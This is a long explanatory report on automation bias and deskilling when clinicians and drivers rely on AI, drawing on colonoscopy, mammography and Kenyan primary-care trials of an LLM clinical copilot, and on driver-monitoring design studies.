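Even if AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so three months was probably too short for them to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or habit, which could reverse much faster than a loss of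 skill.

In one of several letters to the journal about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that endoscopists with software to detect polyps may have put less effort into checking every frame and more into exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the shift should have brought some benefit elsewhere, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

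In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might never develop a good search pattern if they learn to wait for the AI's boxes. They also pointed out that the Polish study's detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

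### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

A Japanese study found no such decline over a much longer period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one center from 2021 to 2023 that had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to the same number without it, matched on patients' characteristics. According to a short commentary on the study, it included 53 endoscopists.

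The team plotted learning curves with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up or down after each examination depending on whether the endoscopist found an adenoma. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the curve, which is easier to see than a shift in noisy monthly averages. Endoscopists who found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving in examinations without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

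These results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but they don't show that endoscopists learned from the AI. Endoscopists often improve over three years, and the study had no group that never used AI, so the curves could have risen even if the software had slowed their progress. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, generally welcomes the findings but notes that developers of the software were on the study team.

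*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, offers a less reassuring reading of the same data. It points out that endoscopists found more adenomas of 6 mm and over without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It argues that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The differences are too large to put down to chance, but the patients were not randomized. Invasive cancers are often hard to overlook, so the twofold difference may mean that more of the people with cancer went to the rooms without AI.

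*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing unassisted performance. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

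| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. They also seem to have found polyps at a higher rate after AI than before, but mainly because those who did the most examinations in the last phase had high rates from the start. Once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after AI. That comparison did not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and had different reasons for their colonoscopies. The experienced group's rate hardly changed at any point. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.70. A fall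 that large would be hard to reconcile with the Norwegian data, but a smaller one would be compatible with them.

Both studies could still be right. The Polish endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people no longer have the software, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill. Their study also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. If the Polish endoscopists mainly overlooked smaller ones, the Norwegian results would not have shown the same lapse.

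This evidence doesn't show how people who trained with AI perform without it. The seven inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and some did very few after AI was removed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomized trials, concludes that this question is the priority for research.

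### Where endoscopists look

Eye tracking can show that people search differently even when they find just as much. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people with varying experience watched 29 colonoscopy clips twice, three weeks apart, once with the detection software's boxes and once without. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false alarms.

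| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 (median) | 16 | 16 |
| Clips in which people wrongly reported a polyp (median) | 4 | 6 |
| Time to spot a polyp (median) | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Distance the eyes traveled, all clips (median) | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes traveled, clips without polyps (median) | 369 cm | 330 cm |

People's eyes traveled about 7% less with the boxes on across all the clips, and 11% less in clips without polyps, where they had to keep searching. Troya and colleagues presume viewers were waiting for a box to appear. The software typically spotted a polyp in 1.16 seconds, but viewers were no quicker with its help, perhaps because they had to check every box. Viewers also made more false identifications with the boxes on, which is a mild form of automation bias.

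Endoscopists whose eyes travel less may be inspecting the lining more thoroughly, since *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* linked slow eye movements with finding adenomas. Where they look may matter more than how far their eyes move. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel tend to find more.

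A randomized trial suggests that this link is at least partly causal. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports that endoscopists found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when a system guided their gaze toward the outer parts of the screen, compared with 39.2% without guidance. They took about the same time, but they knew when they had the guidance, which may have made them try harder. If AI's boxes keep endoscopists' eyes away from the edges of the screen, they could do harm that a count of correctly marked polyps would not show.

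The experiment with clips can't establish that this happens in practice. Its viewers weren't steering a camera, and they did two sessions, too few to form a habit. They also found the same number of polyps either way, but the median was 16 out of 17, which left little room for a difference.

### Automation bias in mammography

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read hundreds of images a week, nearly all from healthy women, so they have a reason to rely on software. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether wrong AI suggestions would mislead radiologists reading mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, describe reports from that period of severe automation bias, in which radiologists tended to follow wrong suggestions on both healthy and cancerous images, especially if they were less experienced.

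Al-Bazzaz and colleagues then examined the effect of a real commercial system. Three radiologists assessed old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each examination separately, and if either found it suspicious, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. They read all the images without AI, then again six weeks later with AI marks and scores.

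| | Women with cancer identified | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists caught 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had caught without it. Between the two sessions, they changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to clear, 57 of them wrongly, and only six from clear to suspicious. Most of the changes involved doubtful cases, and the radiologists seldom dropped a finding they had rated as likely to be cancer.

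These radiologists missed 25% of the cancers. They would have missed about 6% if they had recalled every woman whom they or the AI suspected, as the shared-vigilance model assumes, and if their misses had been independent of the AI's. They seem to have used the software more to dismiss their own suspicions than to find cancers they had overlooked.

Part of this was probably a reasonable correction. On a list where half of the women had cancer, the radiologists had become far more suspicious than in ordinary screening, and they recalled a third of the healthy women. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists' own thresholds back toward that level. Even with AI, they identified more of the cancers than the original radiologists had. Requiring more evidence before recalling a woman is different from looking less carefully, although both can lead to missed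 cancers.

Reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, which could mean the radiologists searched less carefully. But the AI session always came second, so they may have become quicker at the task. They would also have changed some of their readings without AI, since people often disagree with their own earlier judgment of a doubtful image. Reversing the order for half of the images would have separated these effects from the effect of the software.

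An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring attention. People looking for breast cancer on mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Clinicians may therefore search differently even before the software gives any advice.

### The Swedish screening trial

The largest trial of AI in mammography shows that such problems need not make screening worse overall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to either one or two radiologists.

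| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are a better test than the number of cancers found, because finding more doesn't help if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

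The published rates imply that radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening than the control group, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would otherwise have appeared at a later screening or never. Earlier detection could still help some of those women, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the reduction in dangerous cancers over the next two years.

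The trial measured the AI and the radiologists together, so it can't show whether the radiologists looked less carefully. They may have, but the combination can still beat two attentive radiologists if the software finds enough of what a less attentive one misses and the radiologist acts on its marks. The trial also reduced how much radiologists had to read, which may have left them fresher for the difficult cases. For a woman at a clinic with a working AI system, the combined result matters more than how well her radiologist would do without it.

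### When the AI is off or wrong

Clinicians' unaided performance matters when the software breaks down or when they move to a hospital that doesn't have it. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the combined trials, and that getting used to it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland if AI caused the entire fall. Endoscopists would then have to use AI in more than about 43% of examinations to find adenomas in more patients overall. A hospital that used it for nearly everyone would find adenomas in many more patients, but one that shared a single unit among several rooms might find them in fewer.

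Even that may be too optimistic because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, the doctors who examined the control groups in the trials may also have been used to AI. If their detection rate was 6 points lower as a result, the software adds only 2 points, and the break-even share rises to 75%. Zhou considers this argument hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before. At her own institution, Stanford, a three-month trial of a detection system found no significant difference, and the unit stopped using it.

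Some early signs suggest that patients benefit from AI despite any loss of vigilance. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference presentation that compared matched American patients from before and after the arrival of AI in colonoscopy. In the later group, 0.11% developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after the examination, compared with 0.21% in the earlier group. Endoscopists may have improved in other ways between the two periods, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

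A working system can also miss polyps, and the clinician will then find them only by continuing to search. In the experiment with clips, four of the five polyps that the software was slowest to spot were also among the five that took people longest. Software and people therefore probably tend to miss the same polyps, and an endoscopist who searches less because no box has appeared is even more likely to miss them. Sessile serrated lesions are a particular worry because they are hard for people to find and may account for a substantial share of the cancers that appear between colonoscopies.

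## What happens when AI checks clinicians' decisions as they work?

A language model can read the notes from a whole visit and question the diagnosis or the prescription, while detection software helps a clinician search an image. The best-studied example is AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It reduced the errors that physicians found in patients' records, but a large trial didn't establish that patients did better. Penda's clinicians ignored good advice from the tool far more often than they followed bad advice.

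### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when the officer clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. But some officers skipped it when they felt confident, so it couldn't help them when they were wrong without realizing it.

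*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that runs automatically. Whenever an officer fills in a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model and shows the result as a color.

| Color | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
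| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

The officer can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a useful yellow alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until she got an alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

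Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. At first it ran them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

Penda also had to avoid alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore alerts because they see so many. It set the threshold for each alert color by putting definitions and examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing patient history details set off too many red alerts in testing, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. During the first month of use, it dealt with alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

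The green checkmark was a late addition. Without it, officers paused in case an alert was coming, a small sign that they were already adjusting their work to the tool. The checkmark removed the wait, but seeing it could also encourage officers to stop thinking about a decision.

### Fewer errors in patients' records

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits. 108 physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The table gives results for the last seven weeks, after a month in which officers got used to the tool.

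| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The published figures imply that physicians reviewing the records still found a treatment error in about 50% of visits with AI, compared with about 57% without it. These reviewers were strict or inconsistent, since two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

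In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, which could be chance. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved. From March, Penda had colleagues coach them and told each officer how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with other people's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made AI Consult faster and more reliable by then. But in the truck trials, warnings also worked better when a supervisor followed up.

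Officers showed no sign of rushing because AI was checking their decisions. Those with AI spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many checks.

### Did officers learn, or did they learn to write notes?

Among officers with AI, the share of visits in which the first check came back red in at least one category fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Among officers without access, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. If officers had become careless because they expected the AI to catch their mistakes, the first check should have come back red more often.

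Changes to the tool are unlikely to explain the fall in red alerts. Penda revised the model's instructions during the first month, and more lenient thresholds would produce fewer red alerts. But the same model was silently checking the other group's records, and the rate of red alerts didn't fall there.

A more serious possibility is that officers changed how they wrote their notes. AI Consult works from the notes, so it can't distinguish an officer who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer from one who never asks. Notes written with AI were already longer at the start, at about 500 characters compared with 400 without it, and by the end they were 600 compared with 490. Officers may also have learned to complete a field before clicking out of it, because leaving it half finished triggers a check. Either habit would reduce red alerts without any change in care.

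Red alerts about treatment alone also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points. That fall is harder to attribute to fuller notes, which didn't always prevent an alert. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The physicians' ratings provide some independent support, since they showed fewer wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines with AI, but the physicians were also judging the records. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write what a language model rates highly.

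Even if the officers did learn, the alerts may not have been the cause. Officers with AI also received coaching and comparisons with their colleagues, which could have improved their work without any software.

The fall also doesn't show that officers remained careful about problems the AI tends to miss. The model that gave the alerts also identified the problems being counted, so the figures left out any error it couldn't detect. The physicians' ratings give an idea of how many such errors there were. The next table shows how often physicians found an error in a record, by the color of the final check, including silent checks.

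| Type of error | Final check red | Final check yellow | Final check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A green check on treatment was a good sign, but physicians still found an error in a third of those visits. The color did not indicate whether officers had chosen the right tests. An officer who took green to mean that the tests were right would be overrelying on the tool, and this would not show up in the red-alert figures.

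Penda could have tested whether officers had learned from the tool or come to depend on it by hiding the alerts from the AI group for a few weeks and having physicians rate those visits. The Polish colonoscopy centers allowed this kind of comparison because they used their software only on some days.

OpenAI had an interest in the result. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The raters didn't know which officers had AI, which limits how much this could have biased their judgments, but it doesn't offer the same protection against bias in interpreting the red-alert figures.

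### A trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in it but gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The trial counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

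Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. At the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with many patients there will look worse whatever tool its officers use. The following invented figures show how this works.

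| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI | Share of patients without AI | Share of patients with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 4% | 3% | 30% | 60% |
| Clinic B | 1% | 0.75% | 70% | 40% |
| Both clinics | 1.9% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, AI prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because more of the AI group's patients went to Clinic A. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of what AI Consult did in the trial. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

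Six Kenyan family physicians also rated 2,000 of the records. When officers had AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for each of their diagnoses, notes and treatment plans. But the trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it checked, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and the treatment of high blood pressure. Of the feverish patients whose treatment the team assessed, 42% received the right antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Still, a better-rated record may not mean better care.

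### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses as well as the refusals.

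These figures look more like underuse than automation bias. The trial gave officers no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had coached and ranked them in the earlier study. Njeri says that about half the recommendations are helpful and the rest are seldom wrong. Officers who often see correct but unhelpful advice may start skimming it and miss an important alert.

Following advice less often would protect patients if officers mainly rejected the bad advice, but a study of the earlier, on-request version raises doubts that they do. In that study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing what the officer wrote before consulting the AI, what the AI recommended and what the final record contained.

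The reviewers found potentially harmful AI recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of those visits (58%), the final record fully or partly reflected them. In 118 visits, officers used the AI's advice to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes. The researchers count these as 22% of the cases where the AI gave beneficial advice.

This seems to show that officers were more willing to accept bad advice than good, but the 58% overstates how often the AI misled them. When the researchers reviewed the recommendations flagged as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who never read the AI's response would then appear to have followed it. Good advice usually required the officer to change something, which takes effort and means admitting a mistake. Endorsing a mistake can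 still do harm, because an officer with doubts may stop looking for the right answer.

Ignoring good advice was the more common problem. In 362 visits, officers left a risk in place despite helpful guidance from the AI. If they had followed every recommendation, they might have dealt with up to 362 more risks, but also accepted 48 more harmful suggestions. This doesn't justify always following the tool's advice, because some harmful suggestions could matter much more than some of the missed risks. But for these officers, a campaign that only warned against trusting AI could have done more harm than good.

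### Physicians given wrong advice

Records from real clinics can't show how a clinician would have acted on different advice. A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

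| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second group received advice with errors in only three of its six cases. If those errors had no effect on the other three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases with bad advice than they would have with good advice, despite their training in how to judge AI.

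The trial had no group without AI, however, so it can't show how much worse than usual the misled physicians performed. Good advice probably raised the first group's scores. For example, a physician who would score 75% without AI might score 90% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. The difference between the two groups therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and only the harm is automation bias.

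Newer models don't solve this problem if people still trust them when they are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on how three other language models rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can evidently use flawed advice better when they know which parts to doubt, although the trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

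The format of a model's explanation can also affect whether people accept its mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Would a more reliable model make clinicians check less?

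The Kenyan studies tested GPT-4o, and far stronger models now exist. By July 2025, OpenAI had reported that the later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on its health benchmark. A stronger model should give less harmful advice and miss fewer errors, but none of these studies varied the model's reliability to see whether that changed how carefully clinicians checked its advice.

For harmful advice, the gain from a better model should outweigh any loss of checking. Officers using the first version would have seen a potentially harmful recommendation in about one in 13 consultations. With a model ten times safer, they would see one in about 128, and could easily get out of the habit of looking for them. But even if they accepted every harmful recommendation, it would reach the final record in only 0.8% of consultations, compared with 4.6% in the 2024 study. Officers were already accepting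 more than half of the harmful advice, so a complete loss of checking would less than double the share they accepted.

Higher reliability could also make officers more willing to act on good advice. In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, Penda's staff complained that the AI recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya and tests that clinics like theirs seldom do. Officers might take its alerts more seriously if it made fewer such mistakes. Since they ignored so much good advice, this benefit could be larger than any harm from added trust.

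The outlook is less certain for problems that the AI doesn't flag. Suppose it can't detect a fifth of problems from the notes and misses a fifth of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 36%. An AI that missed only 2% of the detectable problems would lower this to about 22%. In the shared-vigilance model, that improvement disappears if greater trust in the tool raises officers' own miss rate by two thirds. As the AI gets better at reading notes, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from what the notes leave out.

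Officers decide what goes into those notes, so AI Consult receives less information when an officer examines a patient less thoroughly. The officer is then more likely to miss a problem, and the model is less likely to find it. The yellow alert about the baby's heart, for example, was possible only because somebody had measured his heart rate. A truck's camera, by contrast, still records the road when the driver looks away.

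## Which design choices keep people careful?

Most of the studies so far compared people with and without a system. Designers also need comparisons between versions of the same system, which are much rarer. The evidence is fairly strong for human follow-up, moderate for showing people which advice to doubt, and weak or indirect for most other design choices.

### Human follow-up and broader scores

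Drivers have more reason to correct a mistake flagged by an alert if a supervisor will bring it up later. In NIOSH's truck trial, adding coaching to the warning lights cut the odds of risky driving by a further 39%. Coaching takes supervisors' time and has to be kept up. In FMCSA's trial, speeding gradually rose again when managers stopped coaching regularly.

Supervisors can coach drivers only on behavior they know about, so a driver's score should cover speed even if the employer is mainly concerned about fatigue or phone use. After electronic logs stopped truckers from hiding long hours, some seem to have driven faster instead. The score should also account for workload, such as the miles or deliveries expected in a shift. If drivers can keep to a schedule only by speeding, the employer needs to change the schedule.

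The evidence for broader scores is indirect, because none of the trials compared a narrow score with a broad one to see whether risk moved elsewhere. Including more behaviors doesn't have to weaken the feedback. Ebert and colleagues found that feedback on four behaviors together worked about as well as feedback on one at a time. The score must also be strict enough. Their app scored phone use leniently, and drivers didn't use their phones less. Broader scores also require more surveillance, which may lead drivers to avoid the system.

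### Asking for the person's judgment first

A radiologist who has to record a finding before seeing the software's marks must search the whole image unaided. In the shared-vigilance model, this should keep the radiologist's miss rate close to what it would be without AI. The record also shows when the radiologist later changes a correct finding because of the software.

The mammography and colonoscopy trials described earlier did not test this order against the usual one, so they support it only indirectly. In one experiment, people detected less on mammograms when they merely expected AI support. Recording a finding first doesn't remove that expectation, because the reader still knows the software will check the image afterwards.

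The clinic also needs a rule for when the radiologists and the AI disagree. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, recalling every woman flagged by either one would have cut the share of missed cancers from 25% to about 6%, assuming independent errors. But it would also have raised the share of healthy women recalled from 14% to about 36%. The study's sample contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so a real clinic would recall fewer healthy women but face the same tradeoff. As a compromise, the clinic could send disagreements to another reader.

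Asking for a judgment first also reduces the time AI could save. It suits still images and written diagnoses better than live colonoscopy, where a polyp may be in view for only a few seconds.

### Timing alerts to the person's attention

People need an alert early enough to change what they do, but they start to ignore alerts that come too often. Penda moved its checks earlier to give people time to act, but it didn't run a controlled comparison of the two timings, so this is weak evidence. The California work-zone trial offers somewhat better evidence on wording, since notices that named the closed lane seemed to slow drivers more than general instructions did.

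A car can also adjust when it warns or brakes according to whether the driver is watching. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, now awards points for this under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). To earn them, a car's collision warning or automatic braking must act at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, and the change must take effect within a second of the driver looking away. At 70 mph, a car travels about 6 meters in 200 milliseconds.

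Lane keeping should likewise intervene less when the driver is attentive. That could reduce unwanted corrections and persuade more drivers to leave the system on, which only about half did in research that Cicchino cites. Hedlund's conditions suggest little risk compensation, because few drivers would notice a 200-millisecond difference. But the approach relies on the driver monitor, and if the monitor misclassifies a distracted driver as attentive, that driver gets the later warning.

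### Adding up glances

BlueCruise's timer restarted after a 0.2-second look at the road, so in theory a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without a warning. A monitor that adds up the time spent looking away closes most of this loophole. Euro NCAP's standard test counts drivers as distracted once they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

Much depends on when the system restarts its count of time spent looking away. Under Euro NCAP's definition, an episode ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". If a carmaker decided that two seconds was enough, a driver could look away four times for a total of just under 10 seconds, with 0.2-second looks at the road in between, then look at the road for two seconds and start again. The driver's eyes would be off the road almost 80% of the time.

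The month-long studies did not compare the two types of monitor, so the case for adding up glances rests mainly on this kind of reasoning and on the San Antonio crash. Drivers will probably learn to satisfy the new rule, as they did with Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor. They would at least have to look at the road to do it, though they could still be thinking about something else.

The main drawback is more warnings, especially if they interrupt useful glances. Euro NCAP therefore gives points for warning drivers who look at a phone or the entertainment screen. When drivers look at a mirror or the instruments, it gives points only for making emergency systems more sensitive, not for warnings.

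Carmakers could do much of this already. When IIHS first rated the safeguards on partial automation, at least one system did well in each category, though none did well in all of them (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). IIHS's president said that some fixes might need only a software update.

### Steering that the driver can share

With cooperative steering, lane centering stays on when the driver steers within the lane, for example to move over a little while passing a wide truck. If steering switches the system off instead, the driver has to reactivate it or wait for it to come back, which gives them a reason not to steer.

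In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 car owners who regularly used partial automation. When the driver steered, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centering the car. Owners watched three videos filmed from a car of their own make with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, owners said whether they would steer to one side of their lane and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

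| Video | Would steer to one side: cooperative compared with other systems (95% confidence interval) | Would have no hands on the wheel: cooperative compared with other systems (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely (3% to 77% more) | 3% less likely (34% less to 41% more) |
| Truck on the lane line | 26% more likely (8% to 45% more) | 40% less likely (9% to 61% less) |
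| Swerving truck | 29% more likely (12% to 46% more) | 48% less likely (22% to 67% less) |

Few owners of any make said they would take both hands off the wheel, though the relative differences between makes were large. For the swerving truck, 9% of Tesla owners said they would, compared with 11% for GM, 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan.

These are stated intentions, and the owners had chosen their own cars, so people who like to stay involved may prefer a Nissan to a Tesla. The researchers adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free and for what they said they would do without automation, but that may not remove all the differences between the owners. The results for each make also raise doubts about steering.

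| Owners | System stays on when the driver steers? | Would steer to one side past the swerving truck, automation off | Same, automation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No | 48% | 33% |
| GM | No | 45% | 33% |
| Ford | Yes | 43% | 44% |
| Nissan | Yes | 54% | 41% |

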